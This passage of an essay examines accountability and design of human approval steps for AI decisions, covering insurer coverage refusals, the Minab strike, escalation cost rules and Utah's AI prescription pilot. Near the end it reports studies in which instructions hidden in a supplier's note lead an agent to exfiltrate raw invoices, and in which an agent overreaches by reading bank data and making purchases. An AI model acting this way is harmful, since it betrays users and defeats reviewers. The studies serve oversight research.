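The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is more useful to anyone designing an approval step. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when it needed to go down, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

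Elish argues that the certification rules helped to put the blame on the pilots. An autopilot works correctly under those rules as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot had done that, so under the rules only the pilots could have failed. An insurer can shift blame to clinicians in a similar way by calling everything its model writes a "draft". Only the clinician then counts as making decisions, so the model can never count as having made a wrong one.

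People can be quick to blame the operator. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off in self-driving mode. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame, since the job was to watch the road, but the people who disabled the emergency braking faced no charges.

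Elish gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. One likely reason is that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had established the cause. Another is that the technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. The second reason suggests that if the insurer's clinicians can open the patient's file but rarely have time to, they may be easier to blame than if they had no access to it.

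Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are. Her analysis covers public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. The term shouldn't be used to excuse every reviewer who gets into trouble. It doesn't fit LoDuca, for example, who could easily have prevented the problem.

### Who should answer for what

A fairer approach is to divide the work into tasks and ask who could have known about each possible failure and done something about it. For the draft about the ten days, the division might look like this:

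| Task | Who answers for it | A failure they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model and disclosing its weaknesses | The provider | It knew that the model often overlooked walking frames and did not tell the insurer |
| Choosing what to use the model for | The deployer's senior executives | They bought a model tested on hip replacements and used it for strokes |
| Supplying complete records | The deployer, through whoever runs its records | The file lacked last week's physiotherapy notes |
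| Setting workloads and targets | The clinician's manager | Clinicians had 90 seconds for each file |
| Checking the draft | The reviewer | The clinician had the file and 20 minutes, and never opened it |
| Acting on reported mistakes | The manager, and the provider if the fault is in the model | Three clinicians reported the same mistake and nobody corrected it |

Several people can be fully at fault for the same refusal, such as a manager who sets a 90-second target and a clinician who would not have read the file even with more time. There may also be cases where nobody deserves much blame, because even a specialist who reads carefully will occasionally miss something. The family may still have a claim against the insurer in those cases.

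People who share responsibility may each blame someone else. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". The insurer would remove much of this risk by naming one person for each task before it starts to use the model, because the family could then find out who was in charge of the records.

Contracts also divide responsibility, though not always fairly. For example, a provider's terms might make the insurer responsible for the accuracy of everything the model writes. That would be reasonable for mistakes the insurer could find, but it would be a poor defence for a provider that knew of a serious weakness and did not disclose it.

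Patients challenging algorithmic refusals of coverage have mostly sued the companies. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in 2023, concerns nH Predict, a tool that the insurer's subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer relied on these estimates in place of doctors' judgement, and that it lost more than 90% of the appeals against the resulting refusals. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if the 90% figure is correct, it is not the tool's error rate, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases.

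In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those based on the patients' contracts go ahead. The insurer's documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The ruling didn't decide whether the allegations were true, but it shows that promising human judgement can create a separate liability for the deployer that made the promise. In a similar suit, patients allege that doctors at Cigna signed refusals in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The doctors who signed are not the defendants there either, presumably because the company has the contract with the patient and the money to pay damages.

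### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts differ. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), it helped them identify priority targets and choose weapons.

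Accounts differ on how far AI contributed to the strike on a school in Iran. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the military's internal review said that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. Officials quoted in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. According to the same report, Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven, helped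 identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest, because both start with an old record that people had failed to correct. Maven may then have passed on that human error faster than before and made it look more authoritative.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg's report likewise describes Maven as informing a human process. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so this remains an informed opinion. If it is right, the important question is what that person could have known.

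The approver may have known very little about the target. The school had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard's compound, but by 2016 it had its own fence and entrance. Albergotti reports that people normally review such targets again in the last day or two before a strike, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this one. An approver in that position would not have known enough to deserve all the blame.

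Other people can still be responsible. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored these warnings for the sake of "expediency". One source added that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that its findings never reached the database. Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which the report linked to staff cuts.

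If these accounts are accurate, blaming only the person who approved the strike would make that person a moral crumple zone, and blaming Maven would excuse the officials who ignored the warnings. Human Rights Watch (2026) rejects the idea that the strike was a "blameless mistake", because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions, whether or not anyone meant to hit a school. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but convicting an individual would usually also require proof of what that person knew and intended.

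The aftermath is a problem for the IBM argument, which assumes that somebody will answer for a decision made by a person. The Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike. Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A human decision-maker makes accountability possible, but someone outside the organisation also needs the power to demand an explanation.

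The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding the use of AI to verify intelligence. Using more AI makes sense if the main failure was that nobody compared an old record with newer images. Albergotti points out that even an internet search could have revealed the school. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks militaries seldom get tools for preventing such harm because they seldom ask for them. He is more worried about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides.

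### Signing for an output or answering for the process

Organisations that want someone to answer for a model's work can hold the reviewer responsible for each output or a senior person responsible for the whole process.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a form for its agencies dated 16 June, emphasises the reviewer's responsibility. Before releasing an AI output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." The agency must record what needs review, who may review it and who gives final approval. If the use calls for it, the agency can also log reviews and audit the log. In many cases, an ordinary approval such as signing a document or closing a ticket is enough.

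Someone who expects to answer personally for a letter has a reason to read it, and the plain wording makes it hard to pretend that the software is in charge. Oregon also wants AI systems to provide clear citations and traceable sources, which would help reviewers check the systems' output.

However, in the form's example of a low-risk use, the reviewer is to "scan the output" and verify the critical facts, such as names, dates and amounts. A reviewer can do all of that and still miss something the model left out. Asking a reviewer to accept responsibility for the whole output after checking part of it is tolerable for an internal memo, but would be unfair to a clinician deciding about ten days of care. Oregon requires more detailed safeguards for higher-risk uses, and the form refers to the accountability of an agency's leaders. But the form doesn't set out what happens when a reviewer can't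 honestly say the sentence.

According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider human checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want financial institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as the institutions would have done before they used AI.

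Britain's rules for senior managers in finance already require banks to record which senior person is responsible for each part of the business. If the bank breaks the rules in that person's area, regulators can act against them for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This makes it harder for the manager to blame the employee who clicked "approve", because the manager also answers for that employee's workload and training.

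The regulators' approach assigns responsibility better for most of the failures in the insurer's case, because a clinician can correct one draft, but only someone more senior can abolish a 90-second target or stop using the model. Its weakness is that executives are far removed from individual patients. An executive who answers for 100,000 decisions a year may regard a 2% error rate as a good result, even though 2,000 decisions are wrong, including the one about the patient with the broken hip. That patient needs someone who was responsible for reading their file and who could refuse to sign, without penalty, if there wasn't time to read it.

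## When a model may act alone and when a person must decide

If the model handled some requests alone, reviewers would have more time for the others, so an insurer that wants careful review has to decide which requests need it. The usual method is to compare the cost of a review with the cost of the mistakes it would prevent.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that the model's output is right in a particular case, and *L* the loss if a wrong output takes effect. Let *c* now stand for the cost of one review, including the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. If the model acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. A perfect reviewer would remove that loss at a cost of *c*, so the insurer should escalate the case to a person when *c* is less than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or in other words when

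*p* < 1 − *c* ÷ *L*

Suppose a review costs $100 and a wrong decision costs $10,000. The threshold for letting the model act alone is then a 99% chance of being right. If the model is 95% likely to be right, letting it act alone costs an average of $500 a case, and a perfect reviewer would cut that to $100.

Real reviewers miss some errors and introduce others. If a reviewer corrects a share *d* of the model's wrong outputs and spoils a share *f* of its right ones, the expected cost of a reviewed case is

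*c* + *L* × [(1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) + *p* × *f*]

Review pays only if this is less than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which simplifies to

(1 − *p*) × *d* − *p* × *f* > *c* ÷ *L*

With the same invented costs and *p* = 0.95, the reviewer's quality decides the matter:

| Arrangement | *d* | *f* | Decisions that end up wrong | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | – | – | 5% | $500 |
| Weak review | 0.4 | 0.02 | 4.9% | $590 |
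| Strong review | 0.8 | 0.005 | about 1.5% | $247.50 |
| Perfect review | 1 | 0 | 0% | $100 |

The weak reviewer corrects two cases in 100 and introduces errors into almost as many, so the insurer pays $100 for an improvement worth $10. Even a free review would save only $10. The insurer could pay the strong reviewer up to $352.50 a case and still save money.

The escalation threshold also depends on the reviewer. Solving the inequality for *p* gives a threshold of (*d* − *c* ÷ *L*) ÷ (*d* + *f*), which is about 98% for the strong reviewer and 93% for the weak one. An insurer with weak reviewers should therefore send them fewer cases or improve the reviews, but it has to measure *d* and *f* to know whether its reviewers are weak.

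The threshold also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If wrongly approving a request costs $1,000 and wrongly refusing one costs $10,000, the thresholds with a perfect reviewer are 90% for approvals and 99% for refusals. A model that is 95% likely to be right could then approve requests alone but not refuse them. Anthropic's exception for wholly favourable recommendations has roughly this effect.

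The threshold depends heavily on whose losses are included in *L*. An insurer that counts only what it spends on appeals might put the cost of a wrongful refusal at $300, which lowers the threshold to 67%. A patient who goes home too early and breaks a hip would put that cost much higher. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so a regulator checking an insurer's threshold should start with the losses the insurer left out.

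### Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

The rule needs a value of *p* for each case, and the obvious source is the model's confidence. This works only if the model is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 950 of every 1,000 recommendations rated 95% certain are right. If the model's confidence is 99.5% but it is right only 95% of the time, the insurer will let it act alone at a cost of $500 a case, when strong review would have cost $247.50.

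*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models decide when to hand a decision over to a person. The models had to predict whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By comparing cases with different accuracy figures, they estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

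That threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was over 100%, so on the fitted line they would escalate more than half the time even if they were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. None of these thresholds was a mistake in itself, because the researchers had not yet told the models the penalties for errors and escalations. But an insurer that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini to get better predictions could also end up sending far fewer cases to its clinicians.

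DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then withheld the accuracy figure and inferred the models' confidence from how often they escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. This measure is indirect, because a model might escalate for reasons other than low confidence. Still, the results for GPT-5-mini suggest that averages can mislead. Its inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but was as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loans and as much as 27 points too high on some comments.

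Telling models the penalties and letting them reason for longer improved their decisions, but the effects varied by model. When the penalty for an error was four times that for an escalation, a model should have acted alone only if its answer was more than 75% likely to be right. GPT-5-mini made the choice with the lower penalty 65% of the time by default, 76% when told the penalties, and 87% when also allowed to reason for longer. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, neither change made much difference alone, but together they raised the figure from 62% to 79%.

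Further training worked best. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected costs before choosing, it made the right choice almost every time, even about films, which its training had not covered. However, it was reading the accuracy figure, *p*, from the prompt. When they removed that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its success rate fell to about 84%. The model had learned to apply the cost rule without learning its own accuracy. Stronger models released since then may estimate their accuracy better, but an insurer would need to test that on its own cases.

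In this experiment, a prediction counted as right if it matched what people had done. A loan prediction, for example, was right if the lender had made the same decision, whether or not that decision was fair. An insurer that calibrated its model against its own past refusals would learn how likely the model's predictions were to match its clinicians' decisions, not how likely the patient was to need the care.

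A system can also meet its overall target while failing almost all rare cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) examined software that lists every answer it can't rule out. If the list contains exactly one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides. The list was supposed to include the right answer 90% of the time. Across 15 datasets in which one outcome was rare, such as fraud or disease, the standard method included the right answer for an average of only 30.5% of the rare cases. For failures of a truck component, the figure was below 1%.

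Setting a separate target for the rare outcome raised the average to 92%, but also tripled the share of cases sent to a person, from 12.5% to 38%. Singh and colleagues used conventional software that classifies rows of data, not generative models. But the same thing could easily happen at the insurer if its model handled hundreds of ordinary hip replacements well and a few patients with two interacting conditions badly.

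### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold also doesn't account for whether the reviewer would do any better on the same case. Software that uses a method called learning to defer accounts for this by learning from past cases how often the model and each available expert make mistakes on different kinds of case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software then sends each new case to the model or expert with the lowest expected cost of error plus consultation fee.

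In a hypothetical example, the insurer's model is correct in 90% of hip replacement cases and 90% of stroke cases. The insurer's clinician, an orthopaedic specialist, is correct in 97% of hip replacement cases but only 80% of stroke cases. A confidence threshold would treat the two kinds of case alike. Learning to defer would send the hip replacements to the clinician and leave the strokes to the model.

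Montreuil and colleagues add a choice about what information to get for the expert. Suppose the clinician can phone the rehabilitation facility at an extra cost of $50, and the call raises their accuracy on strokes to 95% but makes no difference to hip replacements. With the same $100 review and $10,000 error, the expected costs are:

| Case | Model alone | Clinician | Clinician after a phone call |
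|---|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement | $1,000 | $400 | $450 |
| Stroke | $1,000 | $2,100 | $650 |

The clinician should now decide both kinds of case, but phone only about the strokes.

Software that decides which cases to send to an expert is hard to train because it needs cases where both the right answer and what the expert would have decided are known. A bank eventually finds out whether a payment was fraudulent, but an insurer that refuses ten days of care never sees how the patient would have recovered with that care. The training data may also reflect bad working conditions. If clinicians rushed through past cases to meet a time target, the software will underestimate how much they can add and send them fewer cases, when the better remedy might have been to drop the target.

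### When reviewers are scarce

Even a well-chosen threshold can produce more cases than the reviewers can handle. A clinician who spends 20 minutes on each file can review 24 in an eight-hour day. If the insurer receives 1,000 requests a day and 300 fall below the threshold, it needs at least 13 clinicians. With ten, the backlog grows by 60 files a day. The insurer can then hire more clinicians, escalate fewer cases or let the reviews get shorter. Shorter reviews are the easiest option and the hardest for outsiders to notice, and they will probably lower *d*.

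Limited capacity also changes the cost of a review. The insurer can do only 240 reviews a day, so it should use them where they prevent the greatest loss. If the best case left out would have gained $300 from a review, giving its place to another case costs $300, regardless of the clinician's pay. With a perfect reviewer and a $10,000 error, the threshold for letting the model act alone falls from 99% to 97%.

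*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for sending cases to an expert that changes with the length of the queue. A case goes to the expert only if the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the expert's fee plus the delay that one more case would cause for others. When the queue is full, the model's answer takes effect however doubtful it is.

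This may minimise the total cost, but two patients with identical files could get different decisions because one applied on a busy day. That would be tolerable for refunds on late parcels but is much harder to defend for refusals of care, and it would be illegal where the law allows only a clinician to refuse care. In those cases, the insurer would have to let the requests wait or approve them.

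Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that the insurer finds out whether the model was right only in the cases it escalates. If the model happens to get its first few knee operations right, the insurer stops escalating them and never learns that the good start was luck. Their method therefore assumes at first that the model is less reliable than its results suggest, and escalates more cases until it has enough evidence. It also assumes that experts always give the right answer, but the participants who listened to heart sounds did not.

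### Where the rule gives out

The cost rule doesn't need an agreed price for a harm when every plausible price leads to the same answer. This partly answers the most common complaint about the rule, that some harms have no agreed price. In the earlier example, strong review is worth its cost if an error costs more than about $2,840, so people who agree that a wrongful refusal is worse than that don't have to agree on how much worse. Weak review is worth its cost only if an error costs more than $100,000.

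Treating a harm as priceless doesn't always justify using a reviewer. As *L* grows, the cost of the review becomes irrelevant, but a reviewer who spoils more decisions than they correct still makes outcomes worse, even when each decision is a matter of life and death. The rule can't settle trade-offs between harms to different people, such as whether to make 500 patients wait another day to spare one a wrongful refusal. Someone with the authority to make that choice must decide.

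In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked six models which group a self-driving car should save in an accident. The models escalated the decision to a person between 68% and 100% of the time, and information about accuracy made little difference to most of them. That is sensible behaviour, but a deployer shouldn't rely on it as a safeguard, because the models differed so much on everything else.

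The rule handles irreversible acts poorly because it works with averages. It treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000. Averaging is reasonable for an insurer that makes many small mistakes and can pay for them, but no payment can make up for a patient's death. Requiring a person to approve an irreversible act keeps the choice open a little longer. This helps only if waiting is safer than acting, as it usually is before an amputation but not when a patient is bleeding heavily.

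The rule also fails when nobody knows *p*. To be 95% confident that a model is right more than 99% of the time, an insurer would need to check about 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no mistakes. That figure would hold only for similar cases and until the model changed. Few participants in the heart sound experiment noticed such a change. While *p* is unknown, sending every decision to a person is a reasonable precaution if that person can judge the case independently.

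Coercion by the state is different because having all the numbers would not settle whether a model may act alone. Suppose a police force could save 1,000 hours of officers' time by letting a model order arrests, and one more innocent person would spend a night in a cell as a result. Under the rule, we would compare the two. But that person did not choose the system, can't switch to another police force and gets none of the saving, so the comparison gives them no reason to accept what happened. The arguments from lawful authority and from a claim to a hearing also hold whatever the value of *p*.

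### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah plans to end routine human approval for one common medical decision, the renewal of prescriptions. Since January 2026, the state has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but no controlled substances. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a chatbot asks patients about their medical history, checks a national pharmacy database, and then either renews the prescription or transfers the patient to one of Doctronic's own doctors. The state waived laws that would have prevented this use of AI.

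Doctors were still approving the system's prescription renewals seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Reports often call the system autonomous even so. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes a contract with three phases. Doctors approve the renewals for the first 250 patients before pharmacies receive them. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and reviews are then monthly for the rest of the pilot. Fierce Healthcare reports instead that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. A full review would find the dangerous renewals, though late, whereas a 10% sample would miss most of them.

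There is a good case for the experiment. Mello, in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, points out that renewals are unpaid work for overburdened prescribers and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. A review takes up the doctor's time, and the delay can hurt patients who run out of their medicine. Unlike someone facing arrest, patients choose this service and can go to their own doctor instead.

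The Utah Medical Board (2026) disagrees. It argued in April that every refill requires a new review of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for years. Under the cost rule, the board believes *L* is larger than it looks because the harm builds up slowly. It asked for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. That was a fair answer at the time, but it can't justify the later phases, in which nobody will approve most renewals beforehand. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for continued physician oversight.

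The results from the first five months are encouraging but hard to interpret. The AI recommended renewing about 72% of requests and escalated 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate. This figure is biased upward because the second doctor reviewed only renewals the first had questioned, and so could add approvals but not remove any.

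The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another, so some of the disagreement may be the ordinary kind between doctors. But agreement is not the same as *p*, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, and could therefore have missed the same things it did. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should need access to patients' existing health records. The slides list stronger requirements for records and an independent evaluation among the pilot's improvements.

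Whether 97% would be good enough depends on the harm. If a doctor's check costs $15 and a typical mistake costs $200, the threshold with a perfect reviewer is 92.5%, so an AI at 97% could act alone. If a mistake costs $5,000, the threshold is 99.7%. These prices are invented, but the disagreements the state examined mostly involved mild risks, which suggests the lower threshold may suit many renewals. The first 250 patients provide much less evidence about rare disasters. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of finding none among 250.

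Doctronic also doesn't have to wait for the next phase to change how often a person decides. Doctors thought 31% of the AI's escalations were too cautious, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome". Doctronic has a commercial interest in fewer escalations, so any such change should require the state's approval.

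On this evidence, Utah could reasonably stop requiring prior approval for drugs that rarely cause serious harm and that a patient has taken for years without problems. It has much less reason to do so for all 190 drugs at once. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later phases.

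In October, Utah added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Doctronic's results with renewals are a poor guide to how the acne AI will perform, because a renewal repeats a choice that a clinician has already made for the patient and a first prescription does not.

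## How to design the approval step

Once an organisation has decided that a person must approve something, it still has to choose what that person sees, in what order, and what they are allowed to do about it. The insurer's clinician reads a finished draft and signs it, but there are several other ways to arrange the step:

| Pattern | How it works | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
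| Draft and sign | The model writes a draft, and a person corrects and signs it | A model's error that takes effect because nobody looked |
| Judge first | The person records a judgement, then sees the model's answer | Being pulled towards the model's answer |
| A case for each option | The model argues for every option and recommends none | Being persuaded by a one-sided argument |
| One-way approval | The model may grant a request, but only a person may refuse it | A wrongful refusal that no person considered |
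| Two independent reviewers | Two people decide without seeing each other's answers | One reviewer's lapse |
| Selective confirmation | An agent works alone but stops before costly or irreversible steps | Irreversible harm, and reviewers worn out by constant requests |
| Sampling afterwards | People check some decisions after they have taken effect | Mistakes that build up unnoticed |

### Draft and sign, or judge first

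Draft and sign takes the least effort and suits work that a reader can easily check against a source. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes sorting clinical tasks into tiers. A doctor could sign a model's draft of a clinical note after reading it for errors and omissions. For chemotherapy doses or the choice of treatment, the model could supply information or options, but a physician would make the judgement. Nobody has tested this proposal in a trial.

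Pan and colleagues also describe how the pattern can fail. A model summarises the history of a patient who is short of breath, leaves out a recent change of medication, and presents several unlikely diagnoses as one coherent story. A doctor may spend the whole review checking that story and never consider the change of medication.

Judging first is supposed to prevent this. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose before they saw it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

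Taken together, the three designs that interrupted people made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but participants still followed some on meals where they would have done better alone. Participants over-relied on the AI least with the designs they found hardest and liked least, so an insurer that let its clinicians vote on a new screen could easily end up with the least effective one. The designs most helped people who already enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the reviewers an organisation worries about.

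Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three interventions of this kind did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Answering first did not help the doctors and students who listened to heart sounds either. It also requires clinicians to form a full judgement on every file, which is the work the model was supposed to save. The insurer could reserve this step for the cases most likely to end in refusal, or ask clinicians for one or two facts, such as how far the patient can walk safely, instead of a full judgement.

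### Arguing for every option

A model can also present evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the reviewer. Researchers call this Evaluative AI. In an example from *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a system assessing a mark on the skin rules out unlikely conditions, lists several plausible ones, and gives the evidence for and against each, rather than simply diagnosing melanoma.

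Showing the approver arguments for both options addresses the problem in the analyst experiment, where people tended to adopt whichever defensible option the agent favoured. A clinician who reads good arguments for paying and for refusing at least knows there is a choice.

There is less evidence that this leads to better decisions. More text from a model is not enough. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's help. Adding analyses written by a language model changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the AI, whether they saw the analyses one after another or all at once.

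Arguing both sides can also make a lopsided case look balanced. If nine entries in the file support paying and one supports refusing, a model can still write two paragraphs of equal length. The screen should therefore link every claim to an entry in the file, so that the clinician can see how many entries support each side.

### What the reviewer needs to see

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers do better with the source or with the model's account of it. Participants judged whether answers that an AI had apparently extracted from articles about threatened animals were correct. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a model's explanation of the answer.

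People given the three paragraphs were faster than those given the full article and about as accurate. People given the explanation were also fast, but they accepted more answers and missed more of the errors. For complicated answers, the full article may be safest.

The researchers had told the explaining model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so a model told to look for problems might have been more useful. But the insurer's draft is the same kind of justification, since it gives reasons for a recommendation the model has already made.

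Explanations do help with some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test. They got 72.5% right when they saw the model's explanations and 48.5% when they saw only its answers. The model alone got 60%. Even with the explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the model's errors.

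The two results are compatible if the benefit of an explanation depends on how easily a person can check it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. A reasoning question includes all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the argument and find the bad step. But if an explanation of a patient's case leaves out the fall on the stairs, a clinician can't discover the fall by following the argument.

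Reviewers may also miss a problem because the step an agent asks them to approve looks harmless by itself. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks for permission to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

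Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like this one, using four different screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
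| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final drop in approvals of unsafe requests, from 32.5% to 24%, could be due to chance. The combined statement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of all unsafe requests, and people with more information refused slightly more of the safe ones.

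The screen with the combined statement showed the user's restriction word for word, along with details of the action drawn from a separate record instead of the agent's description. The reviewer could open the events behind each claim. The screen didn't indicate whether the action broke the rules. An equivalent screen for the insurer would show the exact wording of the patient's policy beside the relevant passages in the file.

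The reviewer also needs to know what information is missing. Hossain and colleagues' software gives a separate verdict of "unknown" when its record is incomplete, so that it does not treat missing evidence as a sign of safety. A note saying "no physiotherapy records after Tuesday" is more useful than one saying "87% confident" because it gives the clinician a reason to phone the facility. On the law school questions, people who saw the model's probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answers.

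### One-way approval

Anthropic's exception for wholly favourable recommendations allows a form of one-way approval, in which AI can approve a request without human review but cannot refuse one. Some US state laws similarly let only a clinician refuse care on medical grounds. Patients with straightforward requests get a quick answer without risking a refusal that no person considered.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with an agent that did everyday tasks. In a simulated day, 113 people who did not work in software supervised 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. In a second group, a model either allowed each action or passed it to the person. A third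 group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information.

The model sorted the 18 actions well, allowing eight that the task required and sending the other ten to people for approval, including all seven that went too far. But people then approved those seven 46% of the time. People who reviewed all 18 actions approved the same seven 40% of the time, so having fewer requests to review did not make people noticeably more careful.

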